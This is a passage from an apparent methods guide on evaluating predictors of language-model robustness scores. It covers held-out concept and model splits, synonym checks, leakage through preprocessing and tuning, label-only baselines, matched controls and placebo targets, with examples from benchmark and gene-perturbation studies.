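A predictor that works on new test items may still fail on a new model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested prediction on new items and on new models separately. When a language model is asked to answer as a particular kind of person, changing one attribute of that person, such as their tolerance of risk, shifts the model's answers. The study predicted how further training changes the size of these shifts, using 57 attributes and seven pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after that training.

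Zhou and colleagues fitted a multiplier for each attribute and type of task on 181 questions, then tested the multipliers on 45 new ones. They kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split. For comparison, they fitted one multiplier shared by every attribute. The separate multipliers predicted the new questions better in six of the seven pairs, but only two of the improvements were significant under the strictest test. Even in the clearest case, the model OLMo-3, the typical error in log odds fell only from 1.054 to 1.010.

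Transfer between models was worse. Applying one pair's multipliers to another pair and refitting only the overall strength gave worse predictions than the shared multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers, and significantly worse in 29. Adding a second adjustable number removed the significant losses but produced no significant gain. Even two pairs derived from the same base model gained no significant advantage from each other's multipliers. Evaluators should still keep such pairs on the same side of a model split, since other predictors may well exploit their similarity.

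The results for new conditions depended on the kind of change. When Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, newly fitted multipliers predicted better than rescaled old ones in all six pairs tested. When they changed only the worked examples in the prompt, the old pattern still beat the shared multiplier in four of the six. A test on new examples therefore can't support a claim about new wording. The example grid has five conditions, so splitting it by condition gives only five results, which is weak evidence for a claim about new conditions in general. A claim about new languages would need several languages in the grid.

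Similarity between fitted numbers can't replace these tests. After the rewording, the old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but these fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once Zhou and colleagues subtracted the multipliers' average.

Hiding two axes at once leaves much of the data unused. If the test covers 8 concepts on 1 model, the test set has 8 × 1 × 5 = 40 cells and the training set has 32 × 5 × 5 = 800. The evaluator must discard the other 360, because each would reveal the level of either a test concept or the test model. Hiding one condition as well leaves 8 test cells and 640 training cells, with 552 unused. Rotating through five groups of concepts, six models and five conditions tests every cell once, but takes 150 separate fits. Chen and colleagues' benchmark also divides its cells along two axes, datasets and models. A team needs to hide both concepts and models if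 it wants forecasts of new behaviours on next year's model, but not if it will only ever add behaviours to its current models.

### Checking that a new concept is really new

A test concept may be worded differently from a training concept but mean the same thing. Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *CURI*, a benchmark of 14,929 rules about simple scenes, such as "all objects have the same colour". In each task, a model sees 5 scenes that fit a rule and 20 that don't, and must then classify further scenes. To find equivalent rules, the researchers ran the rules on 990,000 images and grouped those that always gave the same answers. Most rules had no synonym, but some groups contained up to 80 rules.

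Some of these matches were logical, such as "A is greater than B" and "B is less than A". Others held only in those images. For example, no object had a size above 0.7 or a position beyond 8, so asking whether an object passed either limit always gave the same answer. Vedantam and colleagues put each group of matching concepts entirely on one side of their random concept split.

A few overlooked synonyms can inflate a score considerably. If 2 of the 8 test concepts in the example grid have a synonym in training, and the predictor matches them, it can copy the level for a quarter of the test cells from the training data. Its expected R² then rises from 0.35 to 0.475 without any transfer.

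Robustness scores are much less useful for finding synonymous concepts than CURI's images are. Two unrelated concepts in the example grid correlate at 0.70 across their 30 cells, because the same model and condition effects appear in both. Subtracting the average for each model and condition removes that correlation. But 10 of the remaining 15 points of variance are noise, so even perfect synonyms, measured in separate runs, would correlate at only 0.33. With 30 cells, chance alone often produces correlations of 0.2. The evaluator therefore has to compare definitions and test prompts. A reasonable rule is to merge two concepts if a careful reader couldn't sort their mixed prompts by concept.

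Merging synonyms still leaves families of related concepts. Say the 40 concepts form 10 families of four, one of which contains flattery, agreement with false claims, praise for poor work and giving in when a user objects. If an evaluator picks 8 test concepts at random, on average more than 99 per cent of them will have another member of their family in the training set. Suppose 30 of the 50 points of concept variance lie between families. A predictor that can identify each concept's family and has learned the family averages can reach 0.65 on this split, but only 0.35 if the evaluator holds out whole families. The random split is fair for a team that keeps adding variants of sycophancy, but too easy for one that worries about kinds of misbehaviour nobody has catalogued.

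CURI has several splits of increasing difficulty. The easiest tests the training rules on new scenes. Another leaves particular combinations of property and number, such as exactly three squares, out of the training rules. The hardest leave out a shape or some colours entirely, although objects with those properties still appear in the training scenes.

Vedantam and colleagues measured difficulty without a trained network by comparing two ideal reasoners, one that can consider every rule and one that can consider only the training rules. The difference between their scores, called the compositionality gap, is zero when the training and test rules are the same and largest when a colour or shape is new. Neural networks that received a symbolic description of each scene scored well below the unrestricted reasoner. They generally beat the restricted one, except on the split by property and number.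 Like the names-only ceiling, the restricted reasoner is a useful reference because a score above it can't come from the training rules alone.

The choice of test items also affects the gap. With the same split of rules, the gap was 5.5 per cent smaller on average when the scenes that didn't fit the rule were random than when Vedantam and colleagues chose them to be confusing. A benchmark should therefore fix its test prompts as well as its test concepts.

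Otherwise separate concepts can share prompts or source texts. If the tests for refusal and toxicity use the same 100 prompts, any oddity in those prompts affects both scores, and features computed from the prompts will be nearly identical. The evaluator should keep concepts that share texts on the same side of the train-test split, including concepts linked only through a third. If refusal shares texts with toxicity, and toxicity shares others with hate speech, all three belong together. When every concept uses the same texts, the evaluator can divide the texts too, using one half for training concepts and the other for test concepts.

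The evaluator should also check how far each test concept is from its nearest training concept. A text-embedding model, which turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers, can give a rough distance between their definitions. The evaluator can plot prediction error against this distance. If errors are small for concepts close to a training concept and rise to the names-only level for distant ones, the average score mostly reflects how many close concepts the test included. Embeddings can place opposites such as refusal and compliance close together, so a person should read the nearest pairs.

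### Publishing the list of held-out concepts

Other teams can reproduce a concept split only if they know which concepts it holds out. AxBench is a benchmark for steering language models towards thousands of concepts described in words. Its held-in test uses new prompts for concepts seen in training, and its held-out test uses concepts absent from training. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that AxBench's creators defined the held-out test but did not release the list of concepts.

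Jin and colleagues therefore made their own list. They removed 500 concepts from a training set of about 16,000, then drew 100 of those for the held-out test and 100 of the remaining concepts for the held-in test. They published the identifiers of both sets. On the smaller of two Gemma models, their steering method scored 1.025 out of 2 on held-in concepts and 1.015 on held-out ones. An earlier method, HyperSteer, scored 0.742 and 0.608.

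The HyperSteer figures come from previous work, so the two methods may not have been tested on the same held-out concepts. Plain prompting gives some idea of how much this matters. It involves no training, so the difference between its held-in score of 0.731 and its held-out score of 0.762 comes from the test sets or from chance. That difference is small compared with the gap of about 0.4 between the two steering methods on held-out concepts, so the new method's lead is probably real. But holding out concepts at random from a set of 16,000 may leave many of their close relatives in the training set, so the new method's near-perfect transfer might not extend to a concept from an unfamiliar family.

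The number of training concepts had a large effect. Jin and colleagues trained their method on 9, 500, 1,900, 5,500 and 16,000 concepts, and the held-out score rose at every step. Predicting robustness is a different task, and a predictor with only a few inputs needs less data. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a flexible predictor trained on a grid of 40 concepts could learn much that transfers, however many cells the grid has.

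### Splitting along a chosen axis

A random concept split tests on concepts that resemble the training concepts on average. If a team expects future concepts to differ along a particular dimension, it can instead hold out the concepts at one end of that dimension.

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict the movement of cars and other road users. One function assigns each traffic scene a number or a cluster, and a second selects which scenes to hold out. The paper applies three such splits, and a random split for comparison, to the same set of about 45,000 scenes. Each test set contains about 15 per cent of the scenes. The table gives the change between familiar scenes and test scenes, averaged across five models.

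| Scenes in the test set | Error in final position | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Most background road users | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| Highest safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
| Distinct road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

If tested only on the random split, the models would have seemed to handle new scenes easily. The other results depended heavily on the axis used to split the scenes. On safety-relevant scenes, predicted paths led to more collisions, while on the other two splits collisions fell even though predicted positions became less accurate. The three test sets shared only 1 to 9 per cent of their scenes, so they are largely separate tests.

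The held-out end of a scale can be the easier end. The distinct road layouts were mostly long, straight roads, and the simplest model's error in final position fell by 4.6 per cent on them. The first split also changes two things at once, because Navarro and colleagues removed the background road users from the crowded test scenes. They trained each model once per split and attributed all differences to the split. Ordinary variation between training runs could explain some of the differences, but it probably isn't the main reason position errors rise by 10 to 20 per cent on average.

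In the example grid, a team could rank the 40 concepts by their original scores and hide the lowest 6. It should not rank them by their scores under the changed conditions, since those are the outcomes the predictor must forecast. If concept effects follow a bell curve and the original scores rank the concepts in the same order as those effects, a names-only predictor would overestimate the hidden concepts by about 13 points on average, so the test is much harder than a random concept split. This test suits a team that wants forecasts for behaviours its models already handle badly.

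### Leaks that survive a correct split

Even if the split is right, information about the test cells can reach the predictor through its features, preprocessing or tuning. Suppose a predictor of refusal under translation uses the average length of the model's answers to the translated prompts. Anyone computing that length has to run the translated test, and could count the refusals directly. For each feature, the evaluator should write down what someone must run to obtain it, and exclude any feature that requires running the test condition.

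Preprocessing leaks are easy to overlook because preprocessing often happens before the split. A script might calculate each concept's average over the whole grid and store it as a base rate. For a test concept, that average includes the scores the predictor is supposed to forecast. The average is within about a point of the concept's level, so it raises the names-only ceiling for new concepts from 0.35 back to nearly 0.85.

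Normalising the scores can cause a related fault. If a script rescales every concept to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it removes the differences in level between concepts, which account for half of the variance in the example grid. The predictor then no longer has to forecast a new concept's level, and nobody can convert its output back into refusal rates without first measuring that concept. The safe procedure is to calculate every average, scale and base rate from the training cells only, then apply them unchanged to the test cells.

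Tuning leaks information about the test cases when a developer uses them to compare settings. Arif and colleagues trained their random forest only on image tests with up to two changes, but chose its settings by their error on real results from tests with three. Their evaluation then covered every test with three changes, probably including the ones used for tuning. They compared only a few settings, so the effect on the error is probably small. But a team following the same procedure would have to run some of the three-change tests that the method is meant to replace.

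Nested cross-validation avoids this. Pahikkala and colleagues list the choice between simple and nested cross-validation among four factors that can change results dramatically. In the example grid, each outer fold would hide 8 concepts. The developer would divide the other 32 into inner folds, choose the settings on those, and use the 8 hidden concepts only for the final score. The inner folds must also hide whole concepts, as Chen and colleagues left out whole models when they chose their predictor type.

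When the predictor is a language model, its training data may include published scores for the test concepts, however the grid is split. The safest test then uses scores that were still unpublished when that data was collected.

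## Baselines that know only the labels of the grid

Holding out whole concepts makes a test harder, but the score is still hard to interpret without a baseline. An R² of 0.55 on new concepts is good if a table of averages scores 0.35, but poor if a straight line through the original scores reaches 0.58.

The first comparison should be with an identity baseline, a predictor that receives only arbitrary codes for the concept, model and condition, such as C17 for sycophancy. A language model given the real names is not an identity baseline, because it may use information from its training about what they refer to.

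### Formulas and fallbacks

Let μ be the average of all training cells. Let C, M and K be the averages of the training cells that share the test cell's concept, model and condition, respectively. The R² figures below are for the example grid and assume exact averages.

| Baseline | Prediction | If the concept is new | R², random cells | R², new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | μ | μ | 0 | 0 |
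| Concept mean | C | μ | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model mean | M | M | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Condition mean | K | K | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Additive model | C + M + K − 2μ | M + K − μ | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Matrix completion | Additive model plus a correction | M + K − μ | up to 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nearest known rows | Average of the same cell in the five most similar concepts | M + K − μ | up to 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Original score | α + β × original score | Same line, if the original score is available | 0.58 | 0.58 |

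On every axis, if a name is new, μ replaces its average. In the earlier example, model B's sycophancy score under translation was 56. The averages are 62 for sycophancy, 66 for model B and 67 for translation, so the additive model predicts 62 + 66 + 67 − 140 = 55. If sycophancy is new, μ = 70 replaces 62, and the prediction becomes 70 + 66 + 67 − 140 = 63.

Plain averages can be misleading when many cells are missing. If a team tested one concept only on its two strongest models, that concept's average will be too high, and the additive formula will count the models' strength twice. Fitting all the effects together by least squares avoids this and gives the same answer as the formula when the grid is full.

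Matrix completion adds a correction for patterns that the averages miss. The evaluator arranges the example grid as a table with 40 rows, one per concept, and 30 columns, one per pairing of model and condition. In a rank-1 correction, each row and each column gets one number, and the correction for a cell is the product of its row and column numbers. If refusal has 1.5 and the column for model B under translation has −4, the correction is −6 points. A concept with −0.5 gets +2 points in the same column. A rank-2 correction gives each row and column a second number and adds the product of the second numbers to the first product.

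The method cannot estimate a number for a concept with no scores, so the correction has to be zero. In *SimBA*, Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) point out that this kind of completion needs at least one observation in every row and column, and they use other methods for entirely new models.

The nearest-rows baseline finds the concepts whose known scores are closest to the test concept's, then averages their scores for the model and condition being predicted. Averaging reduces the error from the residual in each copied score. Even when the levels match exactly, copying one concept gives an R² of at most 0.70, while averaging five gives at most 0.82.

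For a new concept, the evaluator has no scores to compare and must either use the additive model or pick neighbours by their descriptions. Copying the scores of a randomly chosen concept gives an R² of −0.30, which is worse than the additive model's 0.35. If, as supposed earlier, 30 of the 50 points of concept variance lie between families, copying one concept from the same family gives 0.30, still below the additive model, and averaging three gives 0.53. However, a predictor that uses descriptions to find these relatives has more information than the labels alone.

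The baseline in the last row of the table also uses more than labels. It uses whichever single covariate a sceptic would try first, such as original accuracy, model size or the number of test items. Model size is the same in all of a model's cells, so in the example grid it can explain at most the 0.20 attributed to models. Model size is mainly useful when the test models are new, because they have no earlier results from which to compute a model mean. If a covariate is missing, as when a company hasn't published its model's size, the baseline again falls back to μ.

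Evaluators sometimes build the identity baseline by giving a regression or neural network one yes-or-no input per name. The input for a new name is always zero during training, so the network never learns to use it, and its starting weights may shift the output arbitrarily. Setting the inputs for unseen names to zero at test time avoids that shift.

### Margin over baseline

The margin over baseline is the predictor's score minus the identity baseline's score on the same split. Suppose a team finds a feature of concepts, perhaps how much a behaviour depends on exact wording, that explains 40 per cent of the concept variance. Concept variance is 0.50 of the total, so the feature explains 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of the total variance. The table shows the effect of adding the feature to a predictor that already uses the model and condition averages.

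| Predictor | R², random cells | R², new concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All three names | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Feature, model name and condition name | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Feature and all three names | 0.85 | up to 0.55 |

On new concepts the feature has a margin of 0.20. On random cells its margin is 0, because the concept's name already supplies its level and the feature can't improve on that. If the team leaves the concept's name out, the feature looks 0.30 worse than a lookup table that has learned nothing about robustness. As well as overrating bad predictors, a random split can underrate good ones, so a team that screens features on random cells may discard the only ones that would transfer.

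The last row includes "up to" because, when a concept scores low, the fit can't separate the effect of its feature from the effect of its name. The fit may attribute most of the effect to the names, and the predictor then loses that part on a new concept. A predictor meant for new concepts is safer without concept names.

A feature with a margin of 0.20 over the labels can still add very little if the original scores are available. We assume, as before, that the original scores follow the same sum as the shifted ones, with independent residuals. Adding a new concept's original score on the test model to the model and condition averages gives an R² of 0.73. Adding the feature as well raises this to 0.75, so the feature's margin falls from 0.20 to less than 0.02. The feature would be useful for behaviours that nobody has tested, but hardly worth computing for those with an original score. A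 team should therefore report margins over both the identity baseline and the best covariate that its users would have.

### Predicting the benchmark scores of language models

Completion works well on public benchmark scores, where each test case is a missing cell in a known row and column. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress, a predictor that uses a rank-2 correction and a transformation that stretches scores near 0 and 100. For each model, they hid a random half of its known scores and fitted the predictor to the other half together with the other models' data.

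BenchPress had a median error of 4.63 points on the hidden cells, compared with 10.04 for predicting the average score on each benchmark. Adjusting that average for each model's overall strength, without the transformation, gave an error of 8.19. GPT-5.5 without names had an error of 4.70 on the same cells, so it did no better than BenchPress.

Some regressions on similar models appeared to do as well as BenchPress. One had a median percentage error of 7.75, compared with 7.77 for BenchPress, but it left 28 per cent of the hidden cells blank because it had too few overlapping scores. The blank cells are probably among the harder ones to predict, so the two errors aren't comparable. Every baseline needs a fallback so that the evaluator can score it on all the test cells.

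The advantage of completion also depends on the collection of scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos rebuilt their matrix from two other public sources and compared BenchPress with a baseline that predicts the benchmark's median score for every model. On Every Eval Ever, a large pool of published results, BenchPress had an error of 2.89 points and the median had an error of 7.00. The gap was smaller on HELM, an academic leaderboard, where the errors were 2.87 points for BenchPress and 4.12 for the median.

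For a more realistic test, they predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only older models and a few of the model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one score revealed, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Part of this improvement comes from counting each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and ten are revealed, 40 per cent of the errors are automatically zero. The median over all 25 is then only about a sixth of the way up the hidden scores' errors, ranked from smallest to largest. Excluding the revealed scores would give a better measure of accuracy.

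Subramani and colleagues held out a random 20 per cent of models: 6 of 29 for HELM, 16 of 79 for MMLU (a test of academic subjects) and 9 of 45 for BigBenchLite (a collection of varied tasks). They used each held-out model's scores on a small subset of datasets to predict its scores on the rest. They measured error as the area under the curve of mean squared error against subset size, with scores rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

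Ridge regression, a linear fit that keeps its coefficients small, scored 0.005, 0.002 and 0.002 on the three collections. Averaging the five nearest neighbours scored 0.004, 0.002 and 0.002. A neural network with one hidden layer did much worse, at 0.081, 0.110 and 0.006. Subramani and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted, which is plausible with 23 to 63 training models.

They describe the errors of the simple methods as near zero, which is a bit generous. If the area is an average over subset sizes, 0.004 corresponds to a typical error of about 6 points in 100. They also compare the four methods with one another but not with the baseline of each dataset's average, so the results don't show whether the methods beat that baseline or by how much.

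In both studies, every benchmark in the test cells has scores from other models, and every test model has at least one score of its own. The results are good evidence that simple methods fill gaps in the grid well, and that a more complex predictor of benchmark scores should have to beat those methods. Because neither study hides a whole benchmark, the results don't show that anyone can predict scores on a benchmark that no model has been tested on.

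### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists have argued about baselines for longer, and their tests do include new rows. They try to predict how a perturbation to a cell, such as switching off a gene, changes the activity of thousands of other genes. A perturbation corresponds roughly to a concept, and a cell line (a population of cells that laboratories keep growing) to a model.

A weak baseline made early results look better than they were. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* tested a neural network, GEARS, on genes whose perturbations were not in its training data. For single genes, it compared GEARS with an earlier deep-learning model, a method based on gene networks, and a predictor of no change, but not with the average response to the training perturbations. Valence Labs' *TxPert*, which presents a competing model, cites later work by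 Kernfeld and colleagues in which that average, or the median, predicted individual responses better than GEARS did. It adds that earlier papers have held back fair comparison by leaving out basic baselines.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines, and none of the seven beat them. Five were foundation models, pretrained on very large collections of cell data. For pairs of genes, the baselines were a model that always predicts no change and an additive model, which sums the measured effects of the two single perturbations.

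The preprint *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects do not yet outperform simple linear baselines* reports that for unseen genes the deep models did no better than the training average. But a linear model pretrained on a different perturbation dataset beat all the others.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report that a simple baseline from Pfizer outperformed the best deep-learning methods. *Systema* tested three established methods on ten datasets and found that simple averages performed comparably. For a pair of genes, its baseline averages the typical results of perturbing each gene, and if either gene is new, it substitutes the average over all perturbed cells.

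Builders of newer models have started to include such baselines. *PerturbDiff* (2026) computes averages by perturbation, by cell type, by experimental batch and overall, and reports the average by perturbation because it did best. *OCCAM* (2026) includes the average effect of all training perturbations and, for known perturbations in a new cell line, the effect of the same perturbation in other cell lines. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* adds regressions and neural networks that receive only a code for the perturbed gene.

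In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) investigated why simple methods do so well. They used three foundation models as encoders, which summarise each cell, and paired each with the same kind of decoder, a network that turns the summary into a predicted response. They also fitted a ridge regression to the decoder's inputs. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured changes in gene activity, averaged over four cell lines. Perturbations in the last column had responses unlike any in the training data.

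| Predictor | All test perturbations | Far from training |
|---|---|---|
| Average training response | 0.257 | 0.073 |
| SE-600M with decoder | 0.374 | 0.093 |
| Ridge regression on the same inputs | 0.377 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 with decoder | 0.438 | 0.140 |
| Ridge regression on the same inputs | 0.398 | 0.159 |
| scGPT with decoder | 0.337 | 0.071 |
| Ridge regression on the same inputs | 0.367 | 0.140 |

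All three decoders beat the average training response, by 0.08 to 0.18. Only one beats ridge regression, by 0.04, and the other two do slightly worse. Far from the training data, all three do worse than ridge regression. Yet the split was fairly lenient, because the training data for each cell line included every perturbation in the other three lines, so the test perturbations were new only in combination with the test cell line.

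Zhang and colleagues also built a nearest-rows predictor that uses the measured test response. It averages the five training responses closest to that response, and its correlation was on average 0.137 higher than the decoders'. Nobody could use it before an experiment, and choosing neighbours by the answer inflates its score. But the result suggests that the decoders mostly rely on resemblance to known responses, and do so imperfectly.

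### The dispute over metrics

Defenders of the larger models reply that the usual metrics favour averages. Many perturbations produce similar changes, so the average change correlates well with most of them. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) describes work by Mejia and colleagues showing that unweighted metrics, and those that measure change from untreated cells, reward models whose predictions are all alike. Giving more weight to the genes that respond to each perturbation lowers the average's rank.

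The fullest reply is *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. It checks 13 metrics on 14 datasets, using negative controls that should score badly and positive controls that should score well. Mean squared error and the correlation between predicted and measured changes from untreated cells were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently better calibrated. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes beat the additive baseline for combinations of perturbations.

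The original critics have taken the objection seriously. In slides for a November 2025 workshop, EMBL (2025), the laboratory where Huber works, raises the possibility that the field has used the wrong metrics and presents two alternatives. One is *Systema*'s approach of judging each prediction relative to the other perturbations, so that a model gets no credit for predicting a response they all share.

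Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VCBench*, give reasons to doubt that a better metric will settle the dispute in either side's favour. They tested six predictors and three reference baselines. When they chose test cell lines to be unlike the training ones, rather than at random, the correlation of changes fell by only 3 per cent, but overlap between the predicted and actual 50 most affected genes fell by 21 per cent, so a benchmark that reported only the correlation would have missed most of the decline.

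The simple baselines were not consistently better either. An additive baseline came third in one combined ranking of all nine methods. On new drugs, it predicted the overall size of the response best but got the direction of change right for only about 49 per cent of affected genes, no better than chance. An older deep model, CPA, got about 81 per cent of directions right but predicted responses less than a third of the true size. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, considers the question open and advises choosing metrics to suit the intended use.

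The example grid shows how much the choice of metric can matter. On new concepts, the identity baseline has a pooled R² of 0.35 and the noise ceiling is 0.90, so a better predictor could gain at most 0.55. Within concepts, the baseline scores 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.80, which leaves only 0.10 to gain. The wording feature raises the pooled R² by 0.20 but doesn't improve the within-concept score, because it has the same value in all 30 cells of a concept.

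Pooled R² is the better metric for a team choosing which of 50 new behaviours to test by hand, since the team needs to know which behaviours are fragile. A team choosing the best model for one behaviour needs the within-concept metric and would find the feature useless. A report should give the baseline's score and the noise ceiling on the chosen metric, so that readers can see how much a predictor could have improved on the baseline.

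### Matched controls for derived features

A predictor can beat every label baseline even if the idea behind it contributes nothing. Suppose a team computes a "fragility index" from a text embedding of each concept's description and finds that the index predicts robustness for new concepts. The embedding alone might have predicted robustness just as well. A matched control tests this by fitting the same regression to the raw embedding, with the same tuning and test cells.

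Rodrigues (2026), in *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, applied this control to predictions of how well people remember short videos. The proposed features came from TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain activity from video, sound and text. Because the model works from the clip itself, any success might come from ordinary visual features. Rodrigues therefore ran ridge regression on both the predicted brain activity and the output of V-JEPA2, the visual network inside TRIBE v2, and compared the results.

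The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured memorability. In the first two rows, the training and test clips come from the same dataset.

| Training clips | Test clips | Predicted brain activity | Visual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memento10k | Memento10k | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem | VideoMem | 0.415 | 0.368 |
| Memento10k | VideoMem | 0.377 | 0.301 |
| VideoMem | Memento10k | 0.139 | 0.450 |

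On Memento10k, the visual network used as a control did better than the brain features, which reached a correlation of 0.544. Without the control, that correlation would have looked like good evidence for brain features. Rodrigues had written down beforehand that he expected the brain features to do better by at least 0.02, and he reports that this prediction failed.

The reversal on VideoMem was not part of the plan, so it needed stronger evidence. Rodrigues tested whether the difference between the two kinds of feature varied between datasets, and found that it did, by 0.097 (95 per cent interval 0.032 to 0.160). He also redrew the cross-validation folds ten times, and each time the visual network beat the alternative on Memento10k and lost to it on VideoMem. Two datasets are too few to show which property of a dataset determines which kind of feature does better.

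The brain features might have predicted VideoMem better because they simplify the visual features in a way that suits regression. To check, Rodrigues trained on Memento10k, tested on VideoMem, and tried two simpler versions of the regression on visual features. Stronger regularisation, which limits the size of the regression's coefficients, raised the correlation from 0.301 to 0.325. Compressing the visual features to a few dimensions gave 0.310. Both remained below the brain features' 0.377, so generic simplification doesn't explain the whole advantage. Controls should be tuned in this way because an untuned control is too easy to beat.

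The baseline should also have access to all the information used to compute the proposed features. TRIBE v2 can use sound and text, so the comparison with its visual network is fully matched only if TRIBE v2 predicted brain activity from the images alone.

Pooling the two datasets would have hidden the result, because either set of features could identify a clip's dataset almost perfectly. A pooled regression could therefore gain accuracy just by learning that memorability scores are higher in one dataset. After Rodrigues subtracted each dataset's average, the two kinds of feature scored almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.48.

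If the fragility index only ties with the embedding, it adds no information, though it might still be convenient. A win would be harder to interpret, because the index is computed from the embedding and can't contain anything about the concept that the embedding lacks. It could win simply because one number is far easier to fit to 32 training concepts than a thousand numbers are. The team should also compress the embedding to one or two dimensions, without using the test scores, and check whether the index still wins.

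## Placebo and control targets

A predictor that beats the identity baseline on new concepts must have some information about them. The margin doesn't show how easily the predictor could have memorised the grid, or whether its designer is right about why it works. To find out, evaluators rerun the predictor on data they have made meaningless, or on a real outcome it should be unable to predict.

| Tool | What the evaluator does | Expected result | What a failure means |
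|---|---|---|---|
| Control target | Replaces the scores with artificial ones unrelated to the features | R² of about 0 on new concepts | Above 0 on new concepts, the test scores are leaking. Near 1 on random cells, the predictor can memorise |
| Placebo target | Keeps the features but predicts a different measured outcome, which the claimed cause can't affect | No better than the baseline | The features work through something other than the claimed cause |
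| Placebo features | Keeps the scores but gives each concept, model and condition a random vector | Clearly worse than the real features | The real features may do no more than identify rows and columns |

Researchers use these names loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI models, describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, omitting the grouping that makes the method work. Epidemiologists call a placebo target a negative control outcome. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) use "placebo label" for a role that they reassign at random, rather than for an outcome or a feature. A paper should therefore state exactly what its authors replaced, and with what.

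### Shuffling single cells misses memorisation

The obvious control is to shuffle the example grid's 1,200 scores across all its cells, hide a fifth of them, and refit the additive lookup of concept, model and condition averages. Shuffling removes any relation between the hidden scores and the averages, so the lookup cannot predict them. Its R² falls below zero by about 49/960 ≈ 0.05, because it fits 49 free numbers (a mean, 39 concept effects, 5 model effects and 4 condition effects) to 960 cells of noise.

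The same lookup reaches 0.85 on the real scores, compared with −0.05 on the shuffled ones. The gap reflects a real pattern, because each concept has a stable level. But the shuffle destroyed those levels along with everything else, so the comparison can't distinguish a lookup table from a predictor that would transfer.

A better control target replaces each concept's real level with a random one. The evaluator draws 40 random numbers, one per concept, and writes each number into all 30 cells of its concept.

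| Scores in the grid | Lookup's R², random cells | Lookup's R², new concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Shuffled across single cells | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| One random value per concept | 1.00 | −0.03 |

On random cells the lookup is now perfect, because the other cells of each concept contain the answer. On new concepts it can only predict the average of the 32 training values, which gives an R² of about −1/32. A predictor that copies the most similar training concept has an R² of −1, because the difference between two independent random values has twice the variance of one.

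The 1.00 means that the predictor could have memorised the real grid, not that it did. How easily a predictor can memorise depends on its features as well as its algorithm. A linear regression on *k* features, fitted to 40 random concept values, explains on average *k*/39 of their variance by chance. This fraction is 0.03 with one feature, 0.26 with ten and 1 with 39, so an unrestricted regression on a text embedding of a thousand numbers can memorise any 40 values. A decision tree can do so with one feature, as in the earlier prompt length example.

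An R² well above 0 on new concepts, repeated over many random draws, is a more serious sign. No feature can carry information about the evaluator's random values, so the test values must have reached the predictor. The earlier leak through whole-grid base rates would raise R² on new concepts to about 1, because a test concept's base rate would equal its control value exactly. But the control detects this leak only if the evaluator inserts the random values at the start of the pipeline, so that the base rates are computed from them and not from the real scores.

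### Shuffling whole groups

Shuffling is also the basis of the permutation test. The evaluator measures how well a feature predicts the real scores, then repeats the measurement on many shuffled copies of the scores. The p-value is the share of shuffled copies that the feature predicts at least as well as the real scores. The test is valid only if, for a feature unrelated to the scores, the shuffled copies would be as likely as the original data.

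A feature of concepts is "worthless" if it has no relation to a concept's robustness. In that case, the evaluator could swap refusal's whole row of 30 scores with toxicity's, and the grid would be just as plausible. Swapping single cells, however, would produce an implausible grid whether or not the feature works, because refusal's 30 scores share a concept effect that makes them resemble one another.

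Shuffling single cells greatly understates how much a worthless feature's correlation varies by chance. Across 40 concepts, the feature's correlation with the concept averages has a standard deviation of 1/√39 = 0.16. Concepts account for half of the variance in the 1,200 single-cell scores, so the feature's correlation with those scores has a standard deviation of about 0.16 × √0.5 = 0.11. Shuffling single cells gives 1/√1,199 = 0.03, as though there were 1,200 independent concepts. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 62 per cent of worthless features would then appear significant.

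The evaluator should shuffle the units that the feature describes, keeping all of a unit's cells together. For a feature of concepts, this means shuffling 40 rows. If all the concepts in a family share the feature's value, the evaluator should shuffle whole families instead. Six models can be ordered in only 6! = 720 ways and five conditions in only 5! = 120, so the p-value for a condition feature cannot fall below 1/120, or about 0.008.

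Moving whole rows preserves the model and condition effects, so the lookup still scores 0.85 on random cells and 0.35 on new concepts. A predictor that uses the wording feature from the previous section drops from 0.55 to just under 0.35 on new concepts, as expected if the feature's 0.20 margin is real.

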